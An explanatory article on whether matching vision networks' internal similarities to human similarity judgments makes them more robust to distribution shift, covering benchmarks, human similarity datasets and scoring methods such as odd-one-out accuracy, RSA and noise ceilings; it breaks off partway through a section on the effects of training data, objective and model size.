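# Does aligning network representations with human similarity judgments improve robustness?

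## Why might humanlike similarity make a vision network more robust?

A vision network is a program that learns from example images, most often to name the object in a picture. It turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images with similar lists tend to get similar names. People also find some pictures more alike than others, which researchers can study by, for instance, asking them to pick the odd one out of three. A network's representational alignment with people is the degree to which the similarities between its lists match people's answers.

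People are also good at recognising things in pictures unlike any they have seen before, such as a dog in fog, a dog in a cartoon, or a dog of an unfamiliar breed. Networks have often done much worse, perhaps partly because their representations get the similarities between images wrong. If so, a network with human similarities should fail less.

The better-known meaning of "alignment" in AI is getting a system to act on human values or intentions. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, treats value alignment as a separate goal. Whether a network places a fox nearer to a cat than to a starfish doesn't show whether it acts on human values.

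### From images to distances

The list of numbers is the network's representation of the image, and researchers usually take it from one of the last layers. If the list has 768 entries, each image is a point in a 768-dimensional space. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) write that two sheep should lie close together in this space, and a sheep and a cake far apart. The points' positions relative to one another are what matter, since individual entries seldom mean anything on their own.

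Most computer vision work compares two points $z$ and $z'$ using cosine similarity, $z \cdot z' / (\|z\| \|z'\|)$, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Cosine distance is one minus this value. In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) got comparable results with cosine and straight-line distance across 26 networks, so the choice of measure seems to matter little. Network distances explained 87% of the variance in distances derived from human ratings of the same photographs, while pixel-by-pixel differences explained only 8%.

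A representation does nothing until something reads it. The simplest reader is a linear readout. An engineer freezes the network, so that its representations no longer change, and fits only a last step that gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$. The class with the highest score wins. Distances enter here because two images can differ in their score for a class by at most $\|w_c\|$ times the straight-line distance between their representations, so near neighbours tend to get the same label. One kind of readout uses nothing but distances. It assigns an image to the class whose average representation $\mu_c$ is nearest, and since

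$$\|z-\mu_c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\mu_c \cdot z + \|\mu_c\|^2,$$

and the first term is the same for every class, this is a linear readout with $w_c = 2\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\|\mu_c\|^2$.

With plenty of labelled images, most readouts can learn to give a large weight to a feature that barely affects the overall distances, or a tiny weight to one that dominates them. With only one or two labelled images per class, a readout has little data to fit, so its predictions depend mostly on the distances already in the network. If aligning those distances with human similarity judgments helps at all, it should therefore help most when labels are scarce.

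### Two kinds of robustness

Engineers train a network on images from some source and usually test it on further images from the same source. For most of the work on this question the source is ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training images and the test images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well accuracy holds up under such a shift. Five test sets come up again and again, all of them based on ImageNet's classes:

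- ImageNet-V2: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected about 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-A: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, had got wrong.
- ImageNet-C: Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each.
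- ImageNet-R: Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, assembled 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- BREEDS: Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, split broad classes so that a network learns "dog" from, say, poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians.

These test sets differ a lot in severity. ImageNet-V2 is mild. Early tests showed accuracy falling by 11 to 14%, and the fall was later estimated at 3.6% after correcting for a bias in how the images were chosen. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to choose the images, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

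Adversarial robustness is something else. Here an attacker who wants the network to fail computes a small change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, with that network as the target. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the contrast down. Let $f(x)$ be the network's answer for image $x$ and $y$ the right answer. Robustness to a family $C$ of corruptions is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right],$$

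while adversarial robustness is a worst case over all pixel changes $\delta$ within a small budget $b$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

Adversarial robustness does not guarantee OOD robustness, or vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise yet remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 68.6% of ImageNet-R wrong, against 63.9% for the ordinary version. Its accuracy dropped less from photographs to renditions, by 43.5 points against 56.0, but only because its error on photographs was already three times as high. Although the images in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial examples", nobody altered them, so the set measures OOD robustness.

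Even OOD robustness depends on the type of shift. No method tested in the ImageNet-R study helped consistently across the shifts the study covered, so calling a network "more robust" means little without specifying what it is more robust to.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the hypothesis can be written as an argument:

1. People carry what they know about one thing over to another according to how similar the two are to them.
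2. People keep recognising things when the images change.
3. They manage the second because of the first, and a network that reads its answers off the same similarities would manage it too.
4. So a network whose distances match human similarity judgments should be more robust to distribution shift.

The first premise has a long history in psychology. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed what he called a universal law of generalization, under which the tendency to extend a property from one thing to another falls with their distance in "psychological space", steeply at first and then more gently, roughly as $g(d) = ae^{-bd} + c$. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) describes his explanation for this shape in terms of "consequential subsets". Suppose an animal has learned that one berry is edible but doesn't know how wide the class of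 edible berries is. It has to allow for every class that contains this berry. Nearly all of those classes also contain a very similar berry, but few contain a very different one.

Shepard's evidence came from simple stimuli like colours and shapes. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They took 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were and collected 390,819 new ratings of how likely the animal in one picture was to have a made-up enzyme if the animal in another had it. For each kind of rating, they arranged the pictures in a four-dimensional space so that distance tracked the ratings, then plotted the ratings against distance. The exponential curve fit better than a straight line in every case.

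That confirms the shape of the fall-off, but it supports the premise less than it seems to, because the distances came from the same ratings they were supposed to explain. A better test is whether similarity ratings predict the enzyme ratings. Those correlations were 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise partly explains why they weren't higher. Two halves of the vegetable enzyme ratings correlated at just 0.19, and the standard correction for unreliable ratings would raise the three correlations to roughly 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72. So similarity probably accounts for most, but clearly not all, of how people generalize about these pictures.

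People sometimes generalize from a rule instead of by similarity. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, taught people that one shade of grey led to an outcome and another did not, then asked about eight shades. People who generalize by similarity should respond most strongly near the shade that led to the outcome, while people who have worked out a rule ("the darker, the more likely") should respond most strongly to the darkest shade, which they never saw in training. Both patterns are well known from earlier experiments, sometimes within a single condition. Recognizing an animal in a photograph is presumably closer to generalizing by similarity, but that is a guess.

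The second premise has better support. For BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues showed people unlabelled groups of pictures from two broad classes and asked them to sort new pictures into the groups. When the new pictures came from unseen subgroups, people lost little accuracy, and on two of the four tasks the loss was within the margin of error. Networks with standard training lost more than 30% in most cases. The comparison somewhat favours people, since they chose between two classes while the networks chose among 13 to 30. The networks also date from 2020. On ImageNet-A, graduate students got about 90% right, but the way the pictures were selected was bound to put people ahead. Pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly were removed, and graduate students then picked visually clear ones from the rest.

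The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise. The case for that premise rests on a diagnosis of what is wrong with networks, given in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AligNet, a method for training networks towards human similarity. The diagnosis is that networks do well on fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and badly on broad ones. In the paper's example, a standard image classifier places lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures share colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas people put lizards with other animals.

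If a linear readout for "animal" is fitted on photographs of mammals and birds, and the network represents a lizard as close to leaves, the readout will probably call the lizard a plant. Fitting the mammals and birds more carefully won't fix that. BREEDS tests nearly this situation. Santurkar and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on pictures from the new subgroups recovered only part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the problem is in the representation rather than the readout. The mistakes on ImageNet-A also suggest a problem with the representation. Hendrycks and colleagues saw networks associate hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders, and shovels with snow, although few people would call a shovel and a snowfield similar.

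Shepard's law alone can't explain why humanlike similarity would make a network more robust, because ordinary networks already follow it. Carstensen and colleagues found that human similarity ratings fall off with a network's distance as the law predicts, even when the network has had no training on human judgments. However, they averaged the ratings within 100 bins of distance before fitting the curve, which hides disagreements about particular pairs. Five of their six picture sets also stayed inside one category, such as fruits or furniture, and a set made only of animals can't show whether a network places a lizard too close to leaves. If networks differ from people in a way that matters for robustness, the difference is in which things are close together rather than in how generalization fades with distance.

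### Where the argument could fail

Human similarity judgments reflect a good deal of knowledge that recognition does not need. The ratings that Marjieh and colleagues analysed separated vegetables that grow above ground from those that grow below it, a distinction that seems unlikely to help anyone recognise a carrot in fog. Similarly, to tell 1,000 classes apart, a readout needs lizards to be separable from everything else, but it may not matter much whether their nearest neighbours are snakes or ferns. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out in their survey that two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, so representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for humanlike behaviour.

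A second gap in the argument concerns the pictures people judge. If people rate clear photographs, their ratings show where a clear lizard belongs relative to a clear snake, but not that a blurred lizard belongs in the same place as a sharp one, which is what ImageNet-C tests. The argument therefore depends on the extra assumption that matching human judgments on clean pictures also makes a network's representations of damaged ones more stable. This assumption is hardly needed for BREEDS, where the task is to place unfamiliar dogs near familiar dogs. It is at least plausible for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, since training on human judgments should lead a network to give less weight to texture and background. It has very little support for adversarial robustness, because an attacker looks for whichever tiny change does the most damage to one particular network, and judgments about lizards and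 snakes provide no information about where that change lies.

Finally, robustness could produce humanlike similarity rather than the reverse. Perhaps people see robustly for some other reason, such as years of watching objects move and change under different light, and their similarity judgments are a by-product. Networks that became robust in other ways might then also develop humanlike similarities, so agreement with people would correlate with robustness without causing it. In that case, pushing a network's distances towards human ones would not make it more robust. Even a strong correlation across existing networks cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing them requires changing a network's similarities on purpose, keeping everything else the same, and measuring whether its accuracy on shifted images changes.

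## How is a network's agreement with human similarity judgments measured?

Researchers measure agreement by scoring a network against a record of which pictures people find similar. There are several such records and several scoring rules, and the choice can affect the result. For example, the same network can agree closely with people under one rule and poorly under another.

### Asking people what is similar

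Most of the work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects with common English names. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three of the photographs and clicks on the one least like the other two. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) scored networks against the first release of these responses, which holds 1.46 million from 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the set to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. Workers earned $0.10 for 20 triplets and typically took just under three seconds per triplet. Hebart and colleagues excluded about 15% of the original answers because they came from workers who clicked too fast, repeated themselves too much or gave more than three different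 ages.

Triplets are easier to answer consistently than ratings, because people don't have to put a number on similarity or agree on what "7 out of 10" means. The third picture also provides context, which can change the answer. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which used a similar task with pictures of materials, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Researchers usually average over such effects. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together across many different third images. This gives one number per pair but doesn't show how the similarity changes with context.

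The THINGS triplets are random, so most of them contain three unrelated objects. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only about one triplet in a thousand would consist of three animals. We can therefore learn much more from the data about whether people group a lizard with a dog or a leaf than about whether they group it with a snake or a tortoise. People also saw only one photograph of each object, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would group two photographs of the same thing. The instructions told people to focus on the object but left open what should make it the odd one out, so each person could mix different criteria as they liked. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* separates these criteria for 190 objects by asking about appearance, about concept and use, and about which things people would expect to find together.

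Multi-arrangement collects more similarity data from each participant. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues had people drag 92 pictures around a circular area on a screen until similar pictures lay close together. After the first round, the software showed smaller groups, 16 pictures on average, chosen because the evidence on their similarities was still weak. A participant completed about 22 rounds in an hour, enough to estimate a distance for all 4,186 pairs. Work on networks mostly uses two later multi-arrangement datasets, both from 2019 and with 20 participants each. Cichy and colleagues used 118 ImageNet photographs. King and colleagues used two sets of 144 photographs, with three photographs of each of 48 kinds of object in each set, so their data show whether people group different pictures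 of the same thing.

However, *SOLID*, a database of 3,498 object pictures built partly with a spatial method, acknowledges the criticism that arranging things on a flat screen limits the number of dimensions people can express. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, so someone who finds four objects equally dissimilar has to misplace at least one, although later rounds with other groupings can correct some of the error.

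The oldest method is to ask people for ratings. Peterson and colleagues (2018) had people rate the similarity of pairs of images within six sets of 120, from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Five of the sets each cover one category, such as furniture or vegetables, and the sixth mixes categories. The single-category sets capture fine distinctions that random triplets mostly miss, but only the mixed set can show whether people separate animals from plants. People also use the scale differently, and averaging their ratings only partly corrects for this.

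In ImageNet-HSJ (Roads and Love, 2021), people judge similarity relative to a query picture. A person sees a grid of nine ImageNet photographs, with the query in the centre, and picks the two most like it. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones to make odd-one-out triplets, about 1.26 million after filtering. One triplet consists of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. With a deer as the query, the canoe is the odd one out, but without the deer it would be just as natural to group the cart with the canoe and leave out the dog. No fixed set of similarities can produce both answers. Letting similarity depend on the query raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, from 58.2% to 68.2%.

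Part of that gain may be an artefact. The two chosen pictures are the ones the person found most like the query, so a model with access to the query can find the odd one out by picking the picture least like it, without comparing the other two with each other. Born and colleagues note that the conversion assumes the two chosen pictures resemble each other, which the original task did not measure.

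BAPPS and NIGHTS are about how alike pictures look more than what they show. In both, a person sees a reference picture and two alternatives and picks the one closer to the reference. BAPPS (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses distorted versions of small photographic patches, and NIGHTS (Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses synthetic images that are usually variations on the same kind of object. These judgments can show whether a network is sensitive to a blur or a change of pose in the way people are, but they provide almost no information on whether it groups lizards with other animals. Agreement on one kind of similarity doesn't guarantee agreement on the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that the middle layers of small networks best match judgments of distorted images, whereas networks' last layers best match the THINGS choices.

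The newest of these datasets, Levels, separates broad distinctions from fine ones. It was part of the AligNet paper, and Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, describe an earlier version of it. It has three types of odd-one-out triplet, all made from ImageNet photographs:

- Coarse: three pictures from three different categories.
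- Fine: three pictures from the same category.
- Class-boundary: two pictures from one category and one from another.

ImageNet has so many classes of dogs and birds that random sampling would have overrepresented them in the triplets, so the researchers first grouped its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled from those. In the final data, 473 people each judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. Born and colleagues found that people answered class-boundary triplets fastest and agreed on them most. On the other two types, people seem to have used more individual strategies. A network can score well on class-boundary triplets and badly on coarse ones, and an average over random triplets would not show this difference.

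Of all these datasets, only BAPPS consists of deliberately damaged pictures, so the others bear only indirectly on the kind of damage in ImageNet-C.

### Odd-one-out accuracy

The simplest score gives the network the same task as the people. Take a triplet with a cat, a dog and a candelabra:

1. Run each picture through the network to get three representations, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair. Suppose cat and dog get 0.8, cat and candelabra 0.2, and dog and candelabra 0.1.
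3. Find the closest pair, here the cat and the dog.
4. Take the remaining picture, the candelabra, as the network's odd one out, and check whether the person picked it too.

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network and the human pick the same odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of one third. Researchers call the score "zero-shot" when, as here, nothing has been fitted to human answers.

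Step 1 involves choosing a layer and a similarity measure. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried both the class scores and the layer just before them, and reported whichever did better. For networks trained on images and text, they used the space that represents both. Trying two layers gave the ImageNet classifiers a small advantage over other networks, for which they tried only one. The choice of cosine similarity matters less. The plain dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors, nearly always gave similar or lower accuracy.

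The score depends only on which pair has the highest similarity. A network that gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.8 gets the same credit as one that gives them 0.21, as long as the other two pairs are at 0.2 or below. This makes it easy to compare networks whose similarities are on different scales, but it ignores how much more similar the top pair is than the others.

### From similarities to probabilities

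People don't always agree on the odd one out, so it is useful to turn the three similarities into three probabilities. The usual way is the softmax. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that $a$ and $b$ are the pair that goes together is

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the choice. With $\tau = 1$, the similarities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 become $e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$, $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$. Divided by their sum, 4.55, they give probabilities of about 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24. So the candelabra is the odd one out with a probability of only 49%, even though the cat and dog are far more similar than either other pair.

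With $\tau = 0.1$ the exponents become 8, 2 and 1, and the first probability rises to 99.7%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the three pairs, so the odd-one-out accuracy stays the same. But the temperature matters a great deal for anything that uses the probabilities themselves. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so a network scored with $\tau = 1$ can't give any pair a probability above about 79%, however obvious the triplet.

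Muttenthaler and colleagues tried several criteria for choosing the temperature, and calibration gave the clearest answer. A network is calibrated if, among the triplets where its top probability is about 60%, people agree with it about 60% of the time. To measure calibration, they sorted the triplets into ten bins by top probability, took the gap between the average top probability and the rate of human agreement in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of triplets. The best temperature is the one with the smallest average gap.

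The three probabilities can also be used to compare a network's uncertainty with people's. Their entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is at most $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, when all pairs are equally likely, and falls to 0 when one pair is certain. In the example it is 1.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. Levels includes response times, so Muttenthaler and colleagues, in the AligNet paper, could test whether people take longest to answer the triplets with the highest network entropy. A network can pick the right odd one out on most triplets and still fail that test if the triplets it is least certain about are not the ones people answer slowly.

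### Fitting a linear transform

Zero-shot accuracy tests a network's distances as they are. But a network may contain the features people rely on and bury them under others, such as texture or background, that take up more of the distance. To find out, researchers keep the network frozen and fit a matrix $W$ that reweights and mixes the features before anyone computes a similarity:

$$S_{ij} = (Wx_i) \cdot (Wx_j) = x_i^\top W^\top W x_j.$$

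If $W$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product. If $W$ has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the first feature counts 9 times as much as before and the second a hundredth as much. Off-diagonal entries combine features.

Muttenthaler and colleagues choose $W$ to make the human answers as probable as possible. If $\{a_s, b_s\}$ is the pair that the person left together in triplet $s$, they look for the $W$ that minimizes

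$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(\{a_s,b_s\}) + \lambda \|W\|_2^2.$$

The first term is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the person's choice. In the cat, dog and candelabra example, a person who picks the candelabra adds $-\log 0.49 \approx 0.72$, and a person who picks the cat adds $-\log 0.24 \approx 1.42$. A model that gave every pair a probability of one third would always add 1.10. Because the formula uses dot products, it needs no separate temperature. Doubling every entry of $W$ multiplies all similarities by four, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four.

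The second term is the regularization, which grows with the size of the entries in $W$. For a network with 768 features, $W$ has 589,824 entries, while THINGS has photographs of only 1,854 objects, so $W$ could easily fit chance patterns in the data. With the regularization, the fitting procedure keeps an entry large only if it improves the predictions enough. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. As $\lambda$ grows, $W$ shrinks towards zero and the predicted probability of every pair approaches one third. In the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead penalize the distance between $W$ and a multiple of the identity matrix, which keeps the similarities close to the network's original ones when the human data give no reason to change them.

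Even with regularization, $W$ can't be tested properly by fitting it on a random nine-tenths of the triplets and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Each object appears in about 2,400 of the 1.46 million triplets, so practically every object in the test would also have appeared in the fitting. $W$ could then score well by learning where those particular photographs belong, without finding any features that matter for new ones.

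Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects instead of the triplets. They assign two thirds of the objects to fitting and one third to testing, and discard every triplet that contains objects from both groups. A random triplet falls entirely within the first group with probability $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$ and entirely within the second with probability $1/27$, so they lose two thirds of the data, leaving about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing. The benefit is that a high score means the reweighting works for objects not used in fitting.

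As a harder test, they applied the matrices fitted to THINGS choices to the pictures from the two multi-arrangement datasets, with no further fitting. Agreement with people rose substantially there too. The participants, pictures and task were all different, so $W$ must have captured something more general than the habits of online workers judging triplets.

The two scores can differ widely. In the AligNet paper, a large version of SigLIP matched 44.2% of the human choices on THINGS before the transform and 61.7% after it. Those results are about a third and roughly 85% of the way from guessing to the best possible score. The score before the transform matters more when labels are scarce and a readout has to rely on the raw distances, while the score after it matters more when labels are plentiful. Neither score measures information that only a nonlinear transform could extract, which Muttenthaler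 and colleagues list as a limitation.

### VICE, a model of the people

The softmax formula also works without a network. VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) gives each THINGS object its own list of numbers and adjusts them to predict the human choices, without processing the pictures. Most of the numbers end up at or near zero, and the remaining dimensions are easy to interpret. The version Muttenthaler and colleagues used has 45 dimensions, with themes such as food, animals, vehicles and sport.

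Such a model is needed because even the enlarged THINGS dataset covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects. A fitted model can predict the missing answers. Hebart and colleagues collected about eight answers for each pair of objects, nearly all with different third objects. They used a predecessor of VICE to estimate the similarity of two objects as the average probability of grouping them over all 1,852 possible third objects.

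VICE also estimates uncertainty, which a single answer can't show. For each object and dimension, it learns a mean and a spread. The AligNet paper drew 50 sets of values from these distributions, computed the three choice probabilities for each set, and averaged the probabilities across sets. A triplet judged by only one person therefore gets an estimate such as 60%, 30% and 10%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also used VICE to break the score down by topic. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly and grouped them by the dimension that contributes most to the winning pair, so they could score a network separately on "animal" triplets or "sport" triplets. The best possible score on each group is 100%, because they had removed the triplets where the human answer differs from VICE's.

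VICE predicts about 64% of all triplets correctly, close to the best possible score. So one fixed list of features per object can predict these choices nearly as well as possible, at least when each list comes from thousands of human answers about that object. VICE provides no features for photographs outside the 1,854, which a vision network has to handle.

### Comparing whole tables of similarities

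Ratings and arrangements produce a number for every pair of pictures, and turning them into triplets would lose information. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the numbers directly. It puts the human similarities for all pairs in one table and the network's similarities for the same pairs in another, then correlates the two. Here is an invented example with four pictures, and so six pairs:

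| Pair | Human rating (0–10) | Human rank | Network similarity | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard, snake | 8.0 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| lizard, fern | 2.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| snake, fern | 2.0 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| fern, cup | 1.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 5 |
| snake, cup | 1.0 | 5 | 0.30 | 4 |
| lizard, cup | 0.5 | 6 | 0.20 | 6 |

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the values and compares only their order. With no ties, it is

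$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Here four pairs are off by one rank each, so $\rho = 1 - 24/210 \approx 0.89$. Ranks are a sensible choice because a rating of 8 and a cosine of 0.6 have no common unit. And if human similarity falls off along a curve as distance grows, as Shepard's law has it, a correlation that looks for a straight line would mark a network down for the shape of the curve alone.

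In the example, the network places the lizard nearer to the fern than to the snake, which is the kind of mistake that motivates alignment. The mistake has little effect on the RSA score, which is 0.89. But the network gets one of the four possible triplets wrong (lizard, snake and fern) and the other three right, so its odd-one-out accuracy is 75%. Both scores describe the same table, so numbers from the two methods are not directly comparable.

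Real tables are larger. The 118 pictures used by Cichy and colleagues make 6,903 pairs, and each set of 144 from King and colleagues makes 10,296. Muttenthaler and colleagues fill in the network's table with the Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's average from it. The pairs are not independent, since one badly placed picture in the 118-picture set affects all 117 pairs it belongs to. To account for this in their error margins, Hebart and colleagues resample whole objects, with all their pairs, instead of individual pairs.

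### How high can a score go?

No network can match every human choice on THINGS, because people give different answers to the same triplet. The noise ceiling estimates the highest expected score for any model. Suppose 60% of people pick the candelabra in some triplet, 20% the knife and 20% the table. A model gives only one answer per triplet, so it can match at most 60% of these choices, by picking the candelabra. The ceiling for the dataset is the most popular answer's share, averaged over triplets.

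Estimating the noise ceiling requires many answers to the same triplets. For the first release of THINGS, researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated the ceiling at 67.22%, give or take about one point. The enlarged release added further sets of triplets, which gave estimates of 68.7% and 67.7%. The AligNet paper uses 66.67%, so the ceiling can only be given as about 67%.

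The method slightly overestimates the ceiling, as Hebart and colleagues note, because it uses the responses themselves to identify the most popular answer. If everyone guessed at random, the true ceiling would be 33%, but the most common of 25 random answers would make up about 43% of them by chance. The error is much smaller for triplets with a clear favourite.

The 67% ceiling reflects both carelessness or indecision within a person and real differences in how people see things. To separate the two, Hebart and colleagues showed the same triplets twice to the same person within one session, at least 16 trials apart. The ceiling within a person was 86.3%. This is an upper limit, because some people may have remembered their first answer, but the gap of nearly 20 points suggests that a good deal of the disagreement is between people. A network that matched one person's similarities could in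 principle go well past 67% on that person's answers, but not on the average person's.

Because ImageNet-HSJ has no repeated trials, Born and colleagues treat triplets as repeats if their pictures come from the same ImageNet classes. This mixes disagreement between people with differences between photographs, so their estimate is rougher than the one for THINGS.

A noise ceiling also differs from human performance, although the two are easy to confuse. Stay with the triplet where opinions split 60, 20 and 20, and imagine a dataset in which every triplet splits that way and people answer independently. How well "people" and "the best model" do then depends on what each is compared with (ties for the majority are broken at random):

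| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | 44% |
| One person with the majority of four others | 49% |
| A model that always gives the most popular answer, with one person | 60% |
| The same model, with the majority of five people | 77% |

The model scores higher than the people in every comparison just by always giving the most popular answer, while individuals give a different answer 40% of the time. Scoring against the majority answer of five people raises the model's score further, because voting cancels some of these individual differences.

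THINGS scores compare a model with individual answers, as in the third row. Levels scores compare it with the majority answer of five people, as in the fourth row, but the human figure reported with them is the kind in the second row. To get that figure, Muttenthaler and colleagues held out each of the five people in turn and checked whether their answer matched the majority of the other four. The match rate was 61.92% on coarse triplets, 65.92% on fine ones and 89.21% on class-boundary ones. The AligNet paper calls these values noise ceilings too, but a model can exceed them. Networks trained with AligNet scored between 65.70% and 68.56% on the coarse triplets, and ViT-L, an image classifier not trained on human judgments, scored 93.67% on the class-boundary ones. These networks agree with the majority more often than a typical person in the group does, which is a much weaker result than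 judging similarity better than people.

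## What decides the agreement: training data, objective or model size?

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) scored nearly 80 existing networks on the THINGS choices and concluded that size and architecture hardly matter, while the training data and the training objective matter a lot. (The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the error in naming an object.) Summarizing this as "scaling doesn't help" would merge three claims: that larger networks agree no better with people, that more training images don't help, and that higher accuracy doesn't help. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal, and newer results complicate all three.

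### Changing one thing at a time

Off-the-shelf networks usually differ in many ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues selected groups of networks within which only one thing varied.

One group of ResNet-50 networks had the same architecture and ImageNet training images but different training objectives. Their ImageNet accuracy was nearly identical, from 76.9% to 78.2%, but their raw odd-one-out accuracy, measured before any linear transform, was 52.8% with cosine softmax and 45.8% with label smoothing. That gap is a fifth of the range between guessing and the noise ceiling. Cosine softmax scores classes by the angle between vectors, which is also how the odd-one-out score compares images, so it may have a built-in advantage. Label smoothing trains the network to give every wrong class the same small probability. For a picture of a lizard, it treats "fern" and "snake" as equally wrong,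 which can't help the network match human similarity judgments.

Another group of 16 networks shared one objective but had different architectures. Their ImageNet accuracy varied much more, from 71.7% to 80.8%, but their agreement with people changed little. Inception-V1, one of the less accurate networks, matched 50.4% of the human choices, and NASNet-L, the most accurate, matched 51.7%. After a linear transform, all 16 matched between 55.0% and 56.1%.

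The objective also matters in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. Two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, pull altered copies of the same photograph together and push copies of different photographs apart. They scored 47.3% and 47.9%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which only use the matching copies, scored 42.4% and 42.3%, although they did better on ImageNet. Two older methods, which train a network either to solve jigsaw puzzles or to tell how far an image has been rotated, did worst, at just under 40%. Neither task requires learning which things are alike.

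These comparisons may reflect more than the training objective. The same study includes two versions of ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet with the standard softmax objective. After a linear transform, the version with 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet matched 56.0% of the human choices, while the version with 82.3% accuracy matched 50.7%. The difference presumably comes from other training settings. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention such settings alongside the objective in their summary, but shorter statements of the claim tend to omit them.

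### Does accuracy matter?

Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated weakly with raw odd-one-out accuracy ($r = 0.099$), so one explains about 1% of the variation in the other. After a linear transform, the correlation was still only about 0.22.

The odd-one-out format itself could hide the benefits of accuracy, so Muttenthaler and colleagues tested networks on 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures whose 100 classes form 20 broad groups. Each triplet had two pictures from one group and one from another, which was the correct answer. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. More accurate networks are therefore better at finding the odd one out when category membership determines the answer, but not at predicting which one people will choose from three things that mostly have nothing in common.

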